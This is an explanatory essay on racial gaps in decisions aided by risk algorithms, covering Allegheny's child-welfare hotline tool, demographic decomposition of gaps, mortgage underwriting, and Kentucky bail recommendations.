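The 6-point difference is smaller than the 8.4 points in the lottery calculation, and several differences in method and data could explain this. Fogliato and colleagues counted reports, and compared those involving a Black child with all others, while Cheng and colleagues counted children. Fogliato and colleagues also used the scores that staff saw, including the faulty ones, which is reasonable for this question because an automated hotline in 2017 would have acted on the faulty scores too. Cheng and colleagues' corrected scores describe the tool as its developers intended it to work.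 Fogliato and colleagues finished their paper before the county sent out its corrected files, and their actual screen-in rate of 57% is close to that in Cheng and colleagues' first data set, so their sample may include some reports on which staff had no choice.

Neither benchmark covers reports about families that get no score. Fogliato and colleagues left these out, about 7% of the reports. An automated hotline would need a rule for them, and that rule could widen or narrow the gap.

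### A hypothetical hotline in the news

The Associated Press published its investigation of the tool on 29 April 2022, the same day as the re-run. It led with the labels, reporting that the tool's scores suggested a "mandatory" investigation for 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. It also reported that social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. If the tool had acted alone to screen in a comparable share of calls, the reporters added, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children. They credited this to a separate study from the month before, and the numbers match Fogliato and colleagues' 66% and 51%. The article mentioned much further down that workers had reduced the disparity the algorithm produced.

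County officials did not dispute the figures. Erin Dalton, director of the Department of Human Services, called the research a hypothetical scenario "so removed from the manner in which this tool has been implemented" that it showed little about the hotline. Officials also objected that the researchers had used old data, which led to the re-run. On 9 May the county published a response listing several points in the article that it considered inaccurate. On 24 May it posted a reply by the Carnegie Mellon researchers to what the county described as inaccuracies in the Associated Press's account of their work.

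City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, repeated the county's objection and called the research "a strange comparison", because officials never use the tool without human input. It also asked why anyone would judge a predictive tool by anything except accuracy, and quoted the researchers saying that the tool alone had been more accurate than the staff. That finding had reversed in the re-run, which the same article quoted as showing that the screen-in rate had not noticeably changed.

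Cheng and colleagues had anticipated the objection, noting that the county had promised never to automate the decision but that critics such as Virginia Eubanks, author of *Automating Inequality*, feared an agency might one day do so to save money. Logan Stapleton told the Associated Press that other agencies looking at such tools vary widely in how much they plan to automate. Dalton agreed that another county could automate the decision, but thought it unlikely because "it doesn't make any actual sense".

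Allegheny's own use of the mandatory label gives a better answer. An earlier version of the county's web page said that allegations meeting this threshold "must be investigated". The 11.7-point gap in mandatory flags is therefore the gap that the county's written policy would have produced among the riskiest fifth to third of children if supervisors had never intervened. The same page justified the tool by comparing past staff decisions with the score. It said that before 2016, staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Those percentages are a problem only if the score is the standard for what staff should have done.

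The objection does hold against anyone who treats the benchmark as a description of what happened at the hotline. In WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*, an interview later in 2022, the host said the tool "was actually flagging two-thirds of black children for investigation". About two-thirds of Black children did get a high or mandatory label, but only the mandatory label made investigation the default, and staff investigated half of them.

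The benchmark also cannot show whether the tool made the hotline more or less equal than before. In a summary for general readers, Stapleton's research group asked how an algorithm with more disparate recommendations could have caused staff to make less disparate decisions, as the county claimed. Both could be true if, for example, the scores changed which cases staff reconsidered. Measuring the tool's effect requires comparing decisions made with and without it, as Grimon and Mills did in a field trial, *Better Together?* (2025). In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the tool's developers had found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity". Rittenhouse and colleagues reported in 2026 that the algorithm had reduced the gap.

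## How much of the final gap runs through the labels, and how much arises within them?

In the first 21 months of Allegheny's tool, the labels alone would have produced a gap of 20 points between Black and white children, but staff decisions left a gap of 9 points. That remaining gap could come from the tool giving Black children the "high" label more often, which it did, and from staff treating Black and white children with the same label differently, which they may have done. A method from demography divides the gap exactly between these two sources, using only each group's label shares and its decision rates within each label.

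### Splitting a difference between two rates

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. The same question applies to the hotline, with risk labels in place of age groups and investigations in place of deaths.

In the notation introduced earlier, w_g(l) is the share of group g with label l, and d_g(l) is the share of those children whom staff screen in. Each label contributes w_B × d_B − w_W × d_W to the final gap, and we can rewrite that difference as

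w_B × d_B − w_W × d_W = (w_B − w_W) × (d_B + d_W)/2 + (w_B + w_W)/2 × (d_B − d_W).

If we multiply out the right-hand side, the mixed terms w_B × d_W and w_W × d_B each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Adding up over all labels gives

final gap = sum over l of [w_B(l) − w_W(l)] × average d(l) + sum over l of average w(l) × [d_B(l) − d_W(l)].

Here "average" means the midpoint between the two groups' values, regardless of group size. The first sum is the between-label part, which is zero if both groups receive each label equally often or if staff screen in the same share of children under every label. The second sum is the within-label part, which is zero if staff screen in equal shares of Black and white children within each label.

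Economists often use a regression version of this decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. For example, it can compare men's and women's average wages, attribute part of the difference to schooling and experience, and leave an unexplained remainder that researchers often read as a sign of discrimination. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out that the Oaxaca-Blinder and Kitagawa methods have the same aim but give the same result only in special circumstances. One such case is when the only explanatory variable is a set of categories, such as risk labels, and the analyst uses the same weights in both methods.

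### The split in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues did not publish this split, but their paper contains enough numbers to calculate it. The table uses their first data set. "High" covers every score of 15 or more, including mandatory screen-ins, and "lower" covers the medium and low labels.

| Share of all children in the group | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| High label, investigated | 48.6% | 33.3% |
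| High label, screened out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Lower label, investigated | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Lower label, screened out | 15.9% | 29.6% |

The 19.5% figure corrects the misprint mentioned earlier, because the printed 29.5% would put the share of white children whom staff investigated at 62.8% instead of 52.8%.

To compare children with the same label, we divide each share by the size of its label group. Staff were somewhat more likely to investigate Black children than white children in both groups. Among children with a high label, they investigated 68.5% of Black children (48.6 out of 71.0) and 65.4% of white children (33.3 out of 50.9). Among those with lower labels, they investigated 45.2% of Black children and 39.7% of white children.

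Among children with a high label, staff screened out 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. The paper reports that staff screened out more Black than white children among those whom the tool alone would have screened in, and gives 22.3% and 17.6%. This is true of the number of children, roughly 5,800 Black and 3,800 white, but the percentages are shares of all children in each group, including those with lower labels. The percentage for Black children is higher only because a much larger share of them had a high label.

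| | High label | Lower label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in label shares, Black minus white | +20.1 points | −20.1 points | |
| Average investigation rate | 66.95% | 42.45% | |
| **Between-label part** | +13.46 | −8.53 | **4.9 points** |
| Average label share | 60.95% | 39.05% | |
| Difference in investigation rates, Black minus white | +3.1 points | +5.5 points | |
| **Within-label part** | +1.89 | +2.15 | **4.0 points** |

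About 4.9 of the 9 points ran through the labels, and about 4.0 arose within them.

### Why staff both narrowed the gap and added to it

With only two label groups, the between-label part is the gap in labels multiplied by the pass-through. A child with a high label was about 25 percentage points more likely to be investigated than a child with a lower one, so the pass-through was about 0.25. Multiplying that by the label gap of 20.1 points gives roughly 4.9 points. Three quarters of the label gap did not carry over into investigations because the label made so little difference to the decision. This fits interviews by Cheng and colleagues, in which four caseworkers and a supervisor said they did not use the tool's recommendation as a baseline for their decisions, and others described the score as one more piece of information.

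Whether staff narrowed the gap or widened it depends on the hotline we compare them with.

| How the hotline decides | Gap |
|---|---|
| Staff follow every label | 20.1 points |
| Staff respond to each label as they did on average, and identically for both races | 4.9 points |
| Both races receive the same mix of labels, and staff treat them as they really did | 4.0 points |
| What happened | 9.0 points |

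Staff narrowed the gap by 11 points compared with the first row but widened it by 4 points compared with the second. Both comparisons use the same children and the same decisions. Low pass-through removed about 15 points from the label gap, and unequal investigation rates under the same label added 4 points back.

A hotline can therefore shrink its gap without treating similar families any more equally. If Allegheny's staff had given the labels half as much weight and changed nothing else, the between-label part would have fallen to about 2.5 points and the final gap to about 6.5.

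Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff narrowed the gap by discounting scores that were high only because a family had a long history with public agencies, which is more common among Black families. If that were the main mechanism, we might expect staff to have screened out high-label Black children more often than high-label white children, but they did so slightly less often. The explanation could still be right if the high-label Black children had more serious scores. But it isn't needed to explain the figures, because giving the label little weight for everyone would have been enough to narrow the gap.

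### How firm the split is

The formula above weights the difference in labels by the average of the two groups' investigation rates. Using only the white rates puts 5.2 points of the gap between labels and 3.8 within them, while using only the Black rates puts 4.7 between and 4.3 within. The two results are close because the high label made almost the same difference to the investigation rate for both groups, 25.7 points for white children and 23.3 for Black children. If staff had followed the labels for one group and ignored them for the other, the between-label part could have been anything from zero to the whole label gap, depending on which group's rates the analyst used.

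The breadth of the labels matters more. Among children counted as high, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children had the mandatory flag. Supervisors screened out 21% of flagged children and sent the other 79% for investigation. Since staff investigated 67% of all high-label children, they must have investigated about 56% of those without the flag. The difference in how often Black and white children were flagged therefore accounts for about 1.8 points of the 3.1-point difference in their investigation rates within the high label. If we treat "mandatory" as a separate label, about 6 points of the 9-point final gap come from differences between labels and about 3 from differences within them.

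The same thing probably happens at the lower end. Among children below the cut-off, 69% of Black children had a medium rather than a low label, compared with 53% of white children. In the county's figures for the first version, the screen-in rate was 11 points higher under medium than under low. Those figures count reports instead of children, but if the same difference held here, another 0.7 points would move out of the within-label part, leaving about 2.3.

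Using finer categories can remove differences that come from the score from the within-label part of the gap. An analyst should therefore use the finest categories that staff saw on the screen, and in this period staff usually saw a number as well as a word. The broad split above probably overstates how differently staff treated children with the same score.

The faulty scores of the first 17 months may have had a similar effect, because staff saw lower scores for some children counted as high when they made their decisions. This mislabeling probably makes pass-through look weaker than it was and shifts part of the gap from between labels to within them.

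The re-run by Stapleton and colleagues gave smaller gaps of 17.9 points in labels and 7.1 in decisions. If pass-through was still about 0.25, about 4.4 points of the decision gap ran through the labels and 2.7 arose within them. The share running through the labels would be slightly larger than in the first analysis.

### What a causal reading needs

The split is arithmetic and holds whatever produced the numbers. The claim that the labels caused 4.9 points of the gap is stronger, because it means the gap would have been 4.9 points narrower if the tool had given Black and white children the same mix of labels and nothing else had changed.

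Statisticians call a variable in the label's position a mediator, because it lies on a path from one thing to another. Race can affect the decision through the label, and it can affect the decision in other ways. Write D(g, l) for the decision on a child of group g with label l, and L_g for the label the child would receive as a member of group g. Then, with E for an average,

effect through the label = E[D(W, L_B)] − E[D(W, L_W)]

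effect by other routes = E[D(B, L_B)] − E[D(W, L_B)].

The effect of race that runs through the labels and the effect that arises within them add up to the total effect of race on the decision. If the necessary assumptions held, the first would be 5.2 points in Allegheny and the second 3.8, using the version of the split based on white children's investigation rates.

One assumption is that nothing unmeasured influences both the label and the decision. It fails at the hotline, because screeners read many of the same records that feed the model and would worry about some families even without a score. Before the tool was introduced, screeners saw no label, so its true effect was zero, yet they investigated 75% of the children whom the tool would have flagged as mandatory and 24% of those it would have labelled low. Kitagawa's formula would still attribute a large part of any gap in those decisions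 to the labels. Part of the 0.25 pass-through in the later data must likewise reflect what staff would have done anyway, so 4.9 points is probably too high an estimate of what the labels caused.

A second assumption is that nothing that influences both the label and the decision is itself a result of race. This is harder to meet, even with perfect records. Suppose that police arrest Black parents more often than white parents who behave in the same way. The jail record then raises the score and also worries the screener. It therefore affects the decision both through the label and separately from it, and without further assumptions no amount of data about the record can divide its effect between the two.

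Treating race as a cause is also difficult. Nobody can change a family's race without changing the rest of its history, so it is unclear what "the effect of race" on a label would mean. Many researchers ask a narrower question: whether a decision changes with what the decision-maker believes about someone's race, which an experimenter can vary, for instance by changing the name on a job application. At the hotline, staff can see the recorded race of everyone on a report, but two caseworkers and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that they did not look at it. Five caseworkers said they did consider it, to allow for bias among the people who report families. A single average effect would combine staff who say they ignore race with staff who say they consider it.

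An agency could better estimate the causal effect of a label by comparing children just below and just above its cut-off. A child who scores 14 and one who scores 15 have nearly the same predicted risk, so a jump in the investigation rate between them would come mainly from the word "high" and the red colour on the screen. This comparison measures the label's effect only near the cut-off, and it does not show whether the number itself influences staff elsewhere on the scale.

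### Direct and systemic discrimination

If staff had treated Black and white children with the same label identically, the within-label part would be zero, but the hotline could still discriminate through the labels. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., where a company required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. The company applied the rule to Black and white workers alike, so there was no gap among workers with the same schooling. The Court still found discrimination, because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job and unequal schooling had left fewer Black workers with one.

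Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, set out a framework that covers both kinds of unequal treatment. Let S be the signal, meaning everything the decision-maker sees about a person apart from the group, and let A(g, s) be the decision for a member of group g with signal s. The researcher also chooses a qualification, y, which fixes what it means for two people to be equally qualified. They then define three terms:

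- **Direct discrimination** occurs when A(W, s) differs from A(B, s), so that two people with the same signal get different decisions because of their group.
- **Systemic discrimination** occurs when equally qualified people from the two groups tend to have different signals, and this leads to different decisions even under a single decision rule.
- **Total discrimination** is the whole difference in decisions between equally qualified members of the two groups.

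For people with qualification y, the total splits as follows:

total = {E[A(W, S) | W, y] − E[A(B, S) | W, y]} + {E[A(B, S) | W, y] − E[A(B, S) | B, y]}.

The first bracket measures direct discrimination by applying two decision rules to the same white signals. The second measures systemic discrimination by applying one rule to two sets of signals. This is Kitagawa's method applied to equally qualified people, and the analyst must make the same choice of weights.

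In an example from the paper, a nurse gives each patient a risk score, and a doctor uses it to decide whom to screen for cancer. Suppose that, among patients with the same medical history, the nurse scores 20% of white patients medium and 30% high, but 20% of Black patients medium and 20% high. The doctor screens white patients with a medium or high score and Black patients only with a high one. As a result, 50% of the white patients and 20% of the Black patients are screened, a gap of 30 points. If the doctor had used the white threshold for everyone, 40% of the Black patients would have been screened, and the gap would have been 10 points. Those 10 points are systemic, because they come from the nurse's scores, and the other 20 are direct.

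The answer depends heavily on how qualification is defined. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study the same doctors. The first gives Black and white patients identical files and finds that the doctors recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. The second gives patients identical histories to tell the nurse and finds a slight disadvantage for Black patients, because nurses record white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds that Black patients fare much worse, partly because they are less likely to know their relatives' medical history. All three economists are correct, but they answer different questions.

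In Allegheny, a researcher who treats all reported children as equally qualified would count the whole 9-point gap as total discrimination. Kitagawa's split would then divide it into 4.9 systemic and 4.0 direct points, but only if staff saw nothing but the label. They also saw the allegations, the family's history and the caller's account, so some of the 4.0 points may come from differences in those. A researcher who defined qualification by the child's real danger would have to subtract the part of the gap that danger explains, but the data needed for this are missing because they include what would have happened if staff had decided differently.

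Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids most of the causal problems, because they assigned both the race and the record themselves. They asked 208 hiring managers to rate résumés for an entry-level job from 1 to 10. In an earlier study by the sociologist Devah Pager, employers had moved 34% of white applicants forward and only 14% of Black applicants with the same qualifications. The researchers used those rates to decide how many fictitious applicants would have entry-level work experience:

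| Set of résumés | Names | Share with entry-level experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | Distinctively white | 33% |
| B | Distinctively Black | 33% |
| C | Distinctively Black | 17% |

Managers rated set C 0.46 points below set A, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The names alone (A against B) accounted for 0.08 of that, and the difference in experience (B against C) for the other 0.39. The managers knew from Pager's findings that earlier discrimination had probably produced the difference in experience, but they still rated set C lower. The experience estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.22), and the direct effect might have been larger among managers who had not read about discrimination immediately beforehand. The version Bohren and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 illustrates the method with two field experiments, and the first found that discrimination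 can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

The same design would work for a hotline. An agency could give screeners fictitious reports and vary the family's apparent race and the tool's label independently, which would separate the effect of race on screeners' decisions from the effect of the label.

### Mortgage denials after an automated recommendation

American mortgage lenders also combine an algorithm's recommendation with a human decision. A lender enters an application into an automated underwriting system, usually one run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which buy or insure most home loans. The system checks the loan's risk and eligibility and returns a recommendation. Fair-lending rules bar it from using race or neighbourhood. The lender's own underwriter then makes the decision, and can approve or deny the loan against the recommendation.

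*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examines nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, using confidential data that lenders must report to the government. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The automated systems recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. Before rounding, the gap was 9.1 percentage points in denials and 8.5 in recommendations.

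The researchers then compared applicants who had received the same recommendation for the same type of loan, and the gap in denials fell to 4.3 points. Differences in recommendations therefore accounted for about 4.8 points of the gap. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Lenders denied about 7% of applications after a favourable recommendation and 60% after an unfavourable one, a difference of 53 percentage points, and 0.53 times the 8.5-point gap in recommendations is 4.5 points. The two figures differ slightly because the regression lets the recommendation's influence vary by type of loan.

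| | Allegheny: investigated | US mortgages: denied |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in labels or recommendations | 20.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Pass-through | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Part running through the labels | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Part arising within them | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Final gap | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |

The last three rows are almost identical, though the two cases differ in everything above them. Allegheny's staff ended with less than half the gap that the labels alone would have produced. Mortgage lenders followed their system more closely, and ended with a slightly larger gap than its recommendations had. (The comparison is approximate, because a regression weights applicants differently from Kitagawa's formula.)

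The 4.3-point gap within recommendations is not a measure of prejudice, because a recommendation, like the label "high risk", covers people with a wide range of risk. Black applicants' credit scores averaged 685, against 726 for white applicants, and lenders often set stricter standards than the automated system. Bhutta and colleagues therefore compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loan sizes, at the same lender and in the same county and month. The gap fell to 2.0 points, which they call "excess denials". Among applicants the system had approved, lenders were more likely to deny Black applicants, and among those it had rejected, they were more likely to approve white applicants.

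Even the 2 points may not all come from unequal treatment. Among applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data, the automated systems recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants. The systems cannot use race, so they must have been responding to facts missing from the data, such as cash savings, and lenders could see those facts too.

To test this, the researchers ranked the largest lenders by how readily they denied white applicants with given characteristics. If Black applicants were weaker on the missing facts, strict lenders should have larger excess denials than lenient ones. Excess denials were 3.8 points in the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 in the most lenient. This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because strict lenders also have more borderline cases, where prejudice could tip the decision. Lenders often attributed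 the excess denials to incomplete applications or trouble verifying information, and the researchers note that this could reflect poorer help for minority applicants. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were more likely than comparable white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork.

In an influential study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found an excess denial rate of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall since then to better compliance with fair-lending law. The unexplained gap is still 1 to 2 points in the version they published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

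Bhutta and colleagues study only direct discrimination, and they say that biased treatment earlier in life may have contributed to the differences in credit scores and debts. Their finding of at most 2 points of direct discrimination is therefore compatible with a much larger amount of what Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination in the other 7 points. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that stricter enforcement of fair-lending law could do little to narrow the gap, and that improving applicants' credit records or measuring credit risk better might do more.

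Lenders also set the cost of the loans they approve. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports gaps in access between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, but almost no gap in cost. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller and the gaps in cost slightly larger, so an analysis that splits only the gap in denials would miss part of the difference in how lenders treat the two groups.

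## Do people respond differently to the same label depending on race?

Allegheny's staff investigated Black children labeled high risk about 3 percentage points more often than white children with the same label. Staff might have investigated these children at the same rates without a label, so the gap does not show whether the label influenced them more when a child was Black. To measure how much the label changed decisions for each group, we need to estimate what staff would have done with the same cases under a different label.

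Suppose four hotlines each investigate 70% of the Black children and 65% of the white children labeled high-risk, but differ in what staff would have done without the label.

| Hotline | Black children, without the label | White children, without the label | Effect of the label, Black | Effect of the label, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | 50% | 45% | +20 | +20 |
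| C | 45% | 50% | +25 | +15 |
| D | 60% | 45% | +10 | +20 |

All four hotlines have the same 5-point racial gap within a label. Staff at hotline A ignore the label and staff at B respond to it equally for both groups, so the gap at A and B comes from something other than how staff respond to the label. Staff at C respond more to the label when the child is Black, which reverses the gap that would exist without it. Staff at D respond more when the child is white, which narrows a 15-point gap to 5.

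In a real agency nobody sees the two "without" columns, so researchers look for events that change the label but not the case. The economist Alex Albright (2025) describes one such study in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl used mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines, and found that recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low changed the sentences judges imposed. Such mistakes are rare, but almost every risk label has a cut-off that researchers can use instead.

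### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Statisticians call the comparison suggested earlier, between children just below and just above a cut-off, a regression discontinuity design. With S for the score, c for the cut-off, D for the decision and G for the group, the jump in decisions for group g is

τ_g = lim(s↓c) E[D | S = s, G = g] − lim(s↑c) E[D | S = s, G = g],

which is the decision rate just above the cut-off minus the rate just below it. The difference in response between the groups is τ_B − τ_W. In practice, researchers take the cases within a few points of the cut-off, fit a line to the decision rates on each side, and measure the distance between the two lines where they meet the cut-off.

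Imagine an agency whose staff see only the label.

| Score | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Black children investigated | 44% | 46% | 60% | 62% |
| White children investigated | 38% | 40% | 50% | 52% |

Within each label, investigation rates rise by 2 percentage points for every step in the score. If the label had not changed at 15, we would expect staff to investigate 48% of Black children and 42% of white children with that score. They investigate 60% and 50%, so the high label raises the rates by 12 and 8 points. Of the 10-point gap between Black and white children who score 15, 6 points would have existed without the high label, and the other 4 arise because the label increased investigations more for Black children.

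The comparison works only if nothing else that matters to the decision changes abruptly at the cut-off. Black and white children near the cut-off can face different levels of danger without invalidating the comparison, because the method compares each group with itself. But if a second rule also took effect at 15, the jump would combine the effects of the label and the rule. Researchers must also assume that staff cannot push a case over the line, for instance by adding a relative to the report. A pile-up of cases on one side of the cut-off suggests that staff have done so. If scores move in coarse steps, the estimate also depends on the fitted lines being right between the steps.

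Staff might investigate a child who scores 20 whatever the label, and researchers can't determine from a study of the cut-off at 15 whether staff do so equally for both groups. The sample also shrinks quickly when researchers keep only cases near the cut-off and then split them by race. If the standard error of each jump in the example were 3 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points, too large to distinguish the 4-point difference from chance.

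A reliable difference in jumps can arise even if no individual treats the groups differently. Black and white families may come before different decision-makers, some of whom pay more attention to labels than others, and this mattered a great deal in Kentucky.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court employee called a pretrial officer telephones a judge within 24 hours, and the judge sets the terms of release in a few minutes. The judge may require the defendant to post money or allow release without it, which Albright calls "lenient bail". From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants using the same twelve-question checklist. Scores of 0–5 were low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Officers told judges the label but not the score. Defendants were not on the call, but judges could sometimes guess race from a name, and the judge's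 form listed the defendant's race.

A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended lenient bail for everyone with a low or moderate label. The recommendation was a default that a judge could override by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Because it did not change how officers calculated the scores, it changed the recommendation attached to a label without changing the risk information.

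The legislature recommended lenient bail for defendants with scores below 14, which covered the low and moderate labels. About 90% of defendants had those labels, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to limit the recommendation to scores below 4.

After the law, defendants just under the cut-off of 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just over it. The recommendation changed at the cut-off, but so did the label, from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction, from about 40% to 60%. The differences in label and felony convictions already existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 points. Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail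 to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

Albright then made a further correction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk label, which some had not asked for before. The cut-off between low and moderate shows how many. The recommendation was the same on both sides of it, so any jump there came from the label alone. Defendants labelled low were 9.9 points more likely than those labelled moderate to get lenient bail after the law and 7.9 points more likely before it. The ratio implies that judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases. With L for the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the corrected effect of the recommendation is

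R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L.

L must be between 0 and 8.1 points to fit the jump before the law, so R is between 4.6 and 6.2. Albright's main result, a 30–40% rise in lenient bail for marginal cases, comes from this range.

### Why judges followed the recommendation

Albright explains the rise by liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. If the judge sets bail that the defendant cannot pay, nobody ever learns whether release would have been safe. In Albright's model a judge demands money when

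P(misconduct if released) / P(detention if money is required) > cost of detaining someone / cost of a visible mistake.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and half of such defendants would stay in jail if the judge required money. The left side is 0.4. If a judge weighs blame for a visible mistake four times as heavily as the harm of detaining someone, the right side is 0.25, so the judge requires money. If the recommendation halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the right side rises to 0.5 and the judge releases the defendant.

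The best evidence for this account comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Judges already knew that these defendants were low risk, so the label gave them no new information. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This result rules out new information as the main cause, but it does not distinguish between fear of blame, deference to the legislature, and the small effort of giving a reason. On the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes the cause more broadly as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover all three explanations.

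### Black and white defendants with the same score

The April 2025 version contains no results by race, but a March 2024 draft (Albright, 2024) compares Black and white defendants before and after the law. Black defendants had higher average scores (6.4 against 5.3), so a smaller share of them were recommended for lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points. Kentucky's judges thus nearly tripled the gap that the labels alone would have produced, while Allegheny's staff roughly halved it.

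The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score alike, or at some scores were more lenient with Black defendants. Afterwards, white defendants were more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score, at every score that carried the recommendation. Above the cut-off, where there was no recommendation, defendants of both races with the same score still had similar results.

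Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more white defendants followed the recommendation more, not because individual judges treated defendants differently by race. When Albright allowed each judge a separate level of leniency before and after the law, and above and below the cut-off, the 8-point difference in response shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

The average effect of a recommendation can differ by race even when no judge takes race into account. In a hypothetical example, one judge sees 900 white and 50 Black defendants, and the recommendation raises that judge's rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another judge sees 300 white and 250 Black defendants, and the recommendation raises that judge's rate by 5 points for both groups. The average effect across the two judges is about 16 points for white defendants and 7.5 points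 for Black defendants.

In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Among the 114 judges with enough cases to measure, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that elected judges feel less protected from criticism in racially mixed places, but the data also fit other explanations. The relationship stayed about as large after Albright accounted for judges' experience, their elections and local crime, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether a county was rural.

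An earlier version, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, July 2019), found more evidence that individual judges respond differently by race. It analysed 383,080 decisions about male defendants from 2009 to 2013. Differences between judges explained most of the growth in the racial gap for low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, the gap remained even among people who came before the same judge in the same month, which Albright called "suggestive evidence" that judges read the same score differently by race. The 2024 draft does not directly refute this result, because it covers both sexes and a shorter period with a single scoring rule, and combines low and moderate risk. But its more careful comparison found little difference within judges. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (Molyneaux, 2024), a law-journal post from April, still cited the 2019 paper for the claim that judges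 override the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants.

The main estimate has also come down from about 50%, the figure in the March 2024 draft and in the September 2024 version that McKay (2025) explained for general readers in *Who decides?*. A journal had asked for revisions, according to Albright's December 2025 CV, so the paper is still changing.

### Predicting risk in online experiments

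Courts rarely let researchers vary what a judge sees, so the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested the question online. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to read short profiles of real defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some workers also saw an algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen found that seeing this estimate raised predictions more for Black defendants than for white defendants, and that workers who deviated from it tended to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

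In a second experiment that year, they compared several ways of presenting the estimate. In one, called "Update", participants predicted the risk first, then saw the algorithm's figure and could revise their own. This allows a measure of pass-through for a single prediction:

influence = (revised prediction − first prediction) / (algorithm's prediction − first prediction).

Influence measures how far a participant moves toward the algorithm's estimate, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they copy it. Someone who says 30%, sees 50% and moves to 40% has an influence of 0.5. Green and Chen found racial differences under every way of presenting the estimate, with the smallest under Update.

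In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, 2,140 participants made decisions as well as predictions. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made people respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9%. Giving more weight to risk can widen the disparity even if nobody considers race, as long as Black defendants already have higher predicted risks. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green argued that these tools do not make decisions objective, because using them "creates numerous sites of discretion".

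Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the Update experiment as part of a larger study, using the same 300 defendants and the same algorithm. When the algorithm's figure was higher than the participant's first guess, its influence was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. When the figure was lower, its influence was 0.28 for Black defendants and 0.31 for white defendants, a difference that could be chance. The effect is small in practice, since a figure 20 points above the first guess would raise the prediction by 7 points for a Black defendant and 5.4 points for a white defendant.

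Noti and Chen did not replicate the other difference that Green and Chen had reported. On average, participants gave higher figures than the algorithm for defendants of both races, by slightly more for white defendants. Chen worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, which makes the failure to replicate this difference more telling.

The profiles described real people, and their race was not randomised. The groups may have differed in prior arrests or type of offence, and those differences, rather than race, could have made advice to raise a risk estimate more convincing for Black defendants. An experimenter could settle this by showing the same profile with only the race changed.

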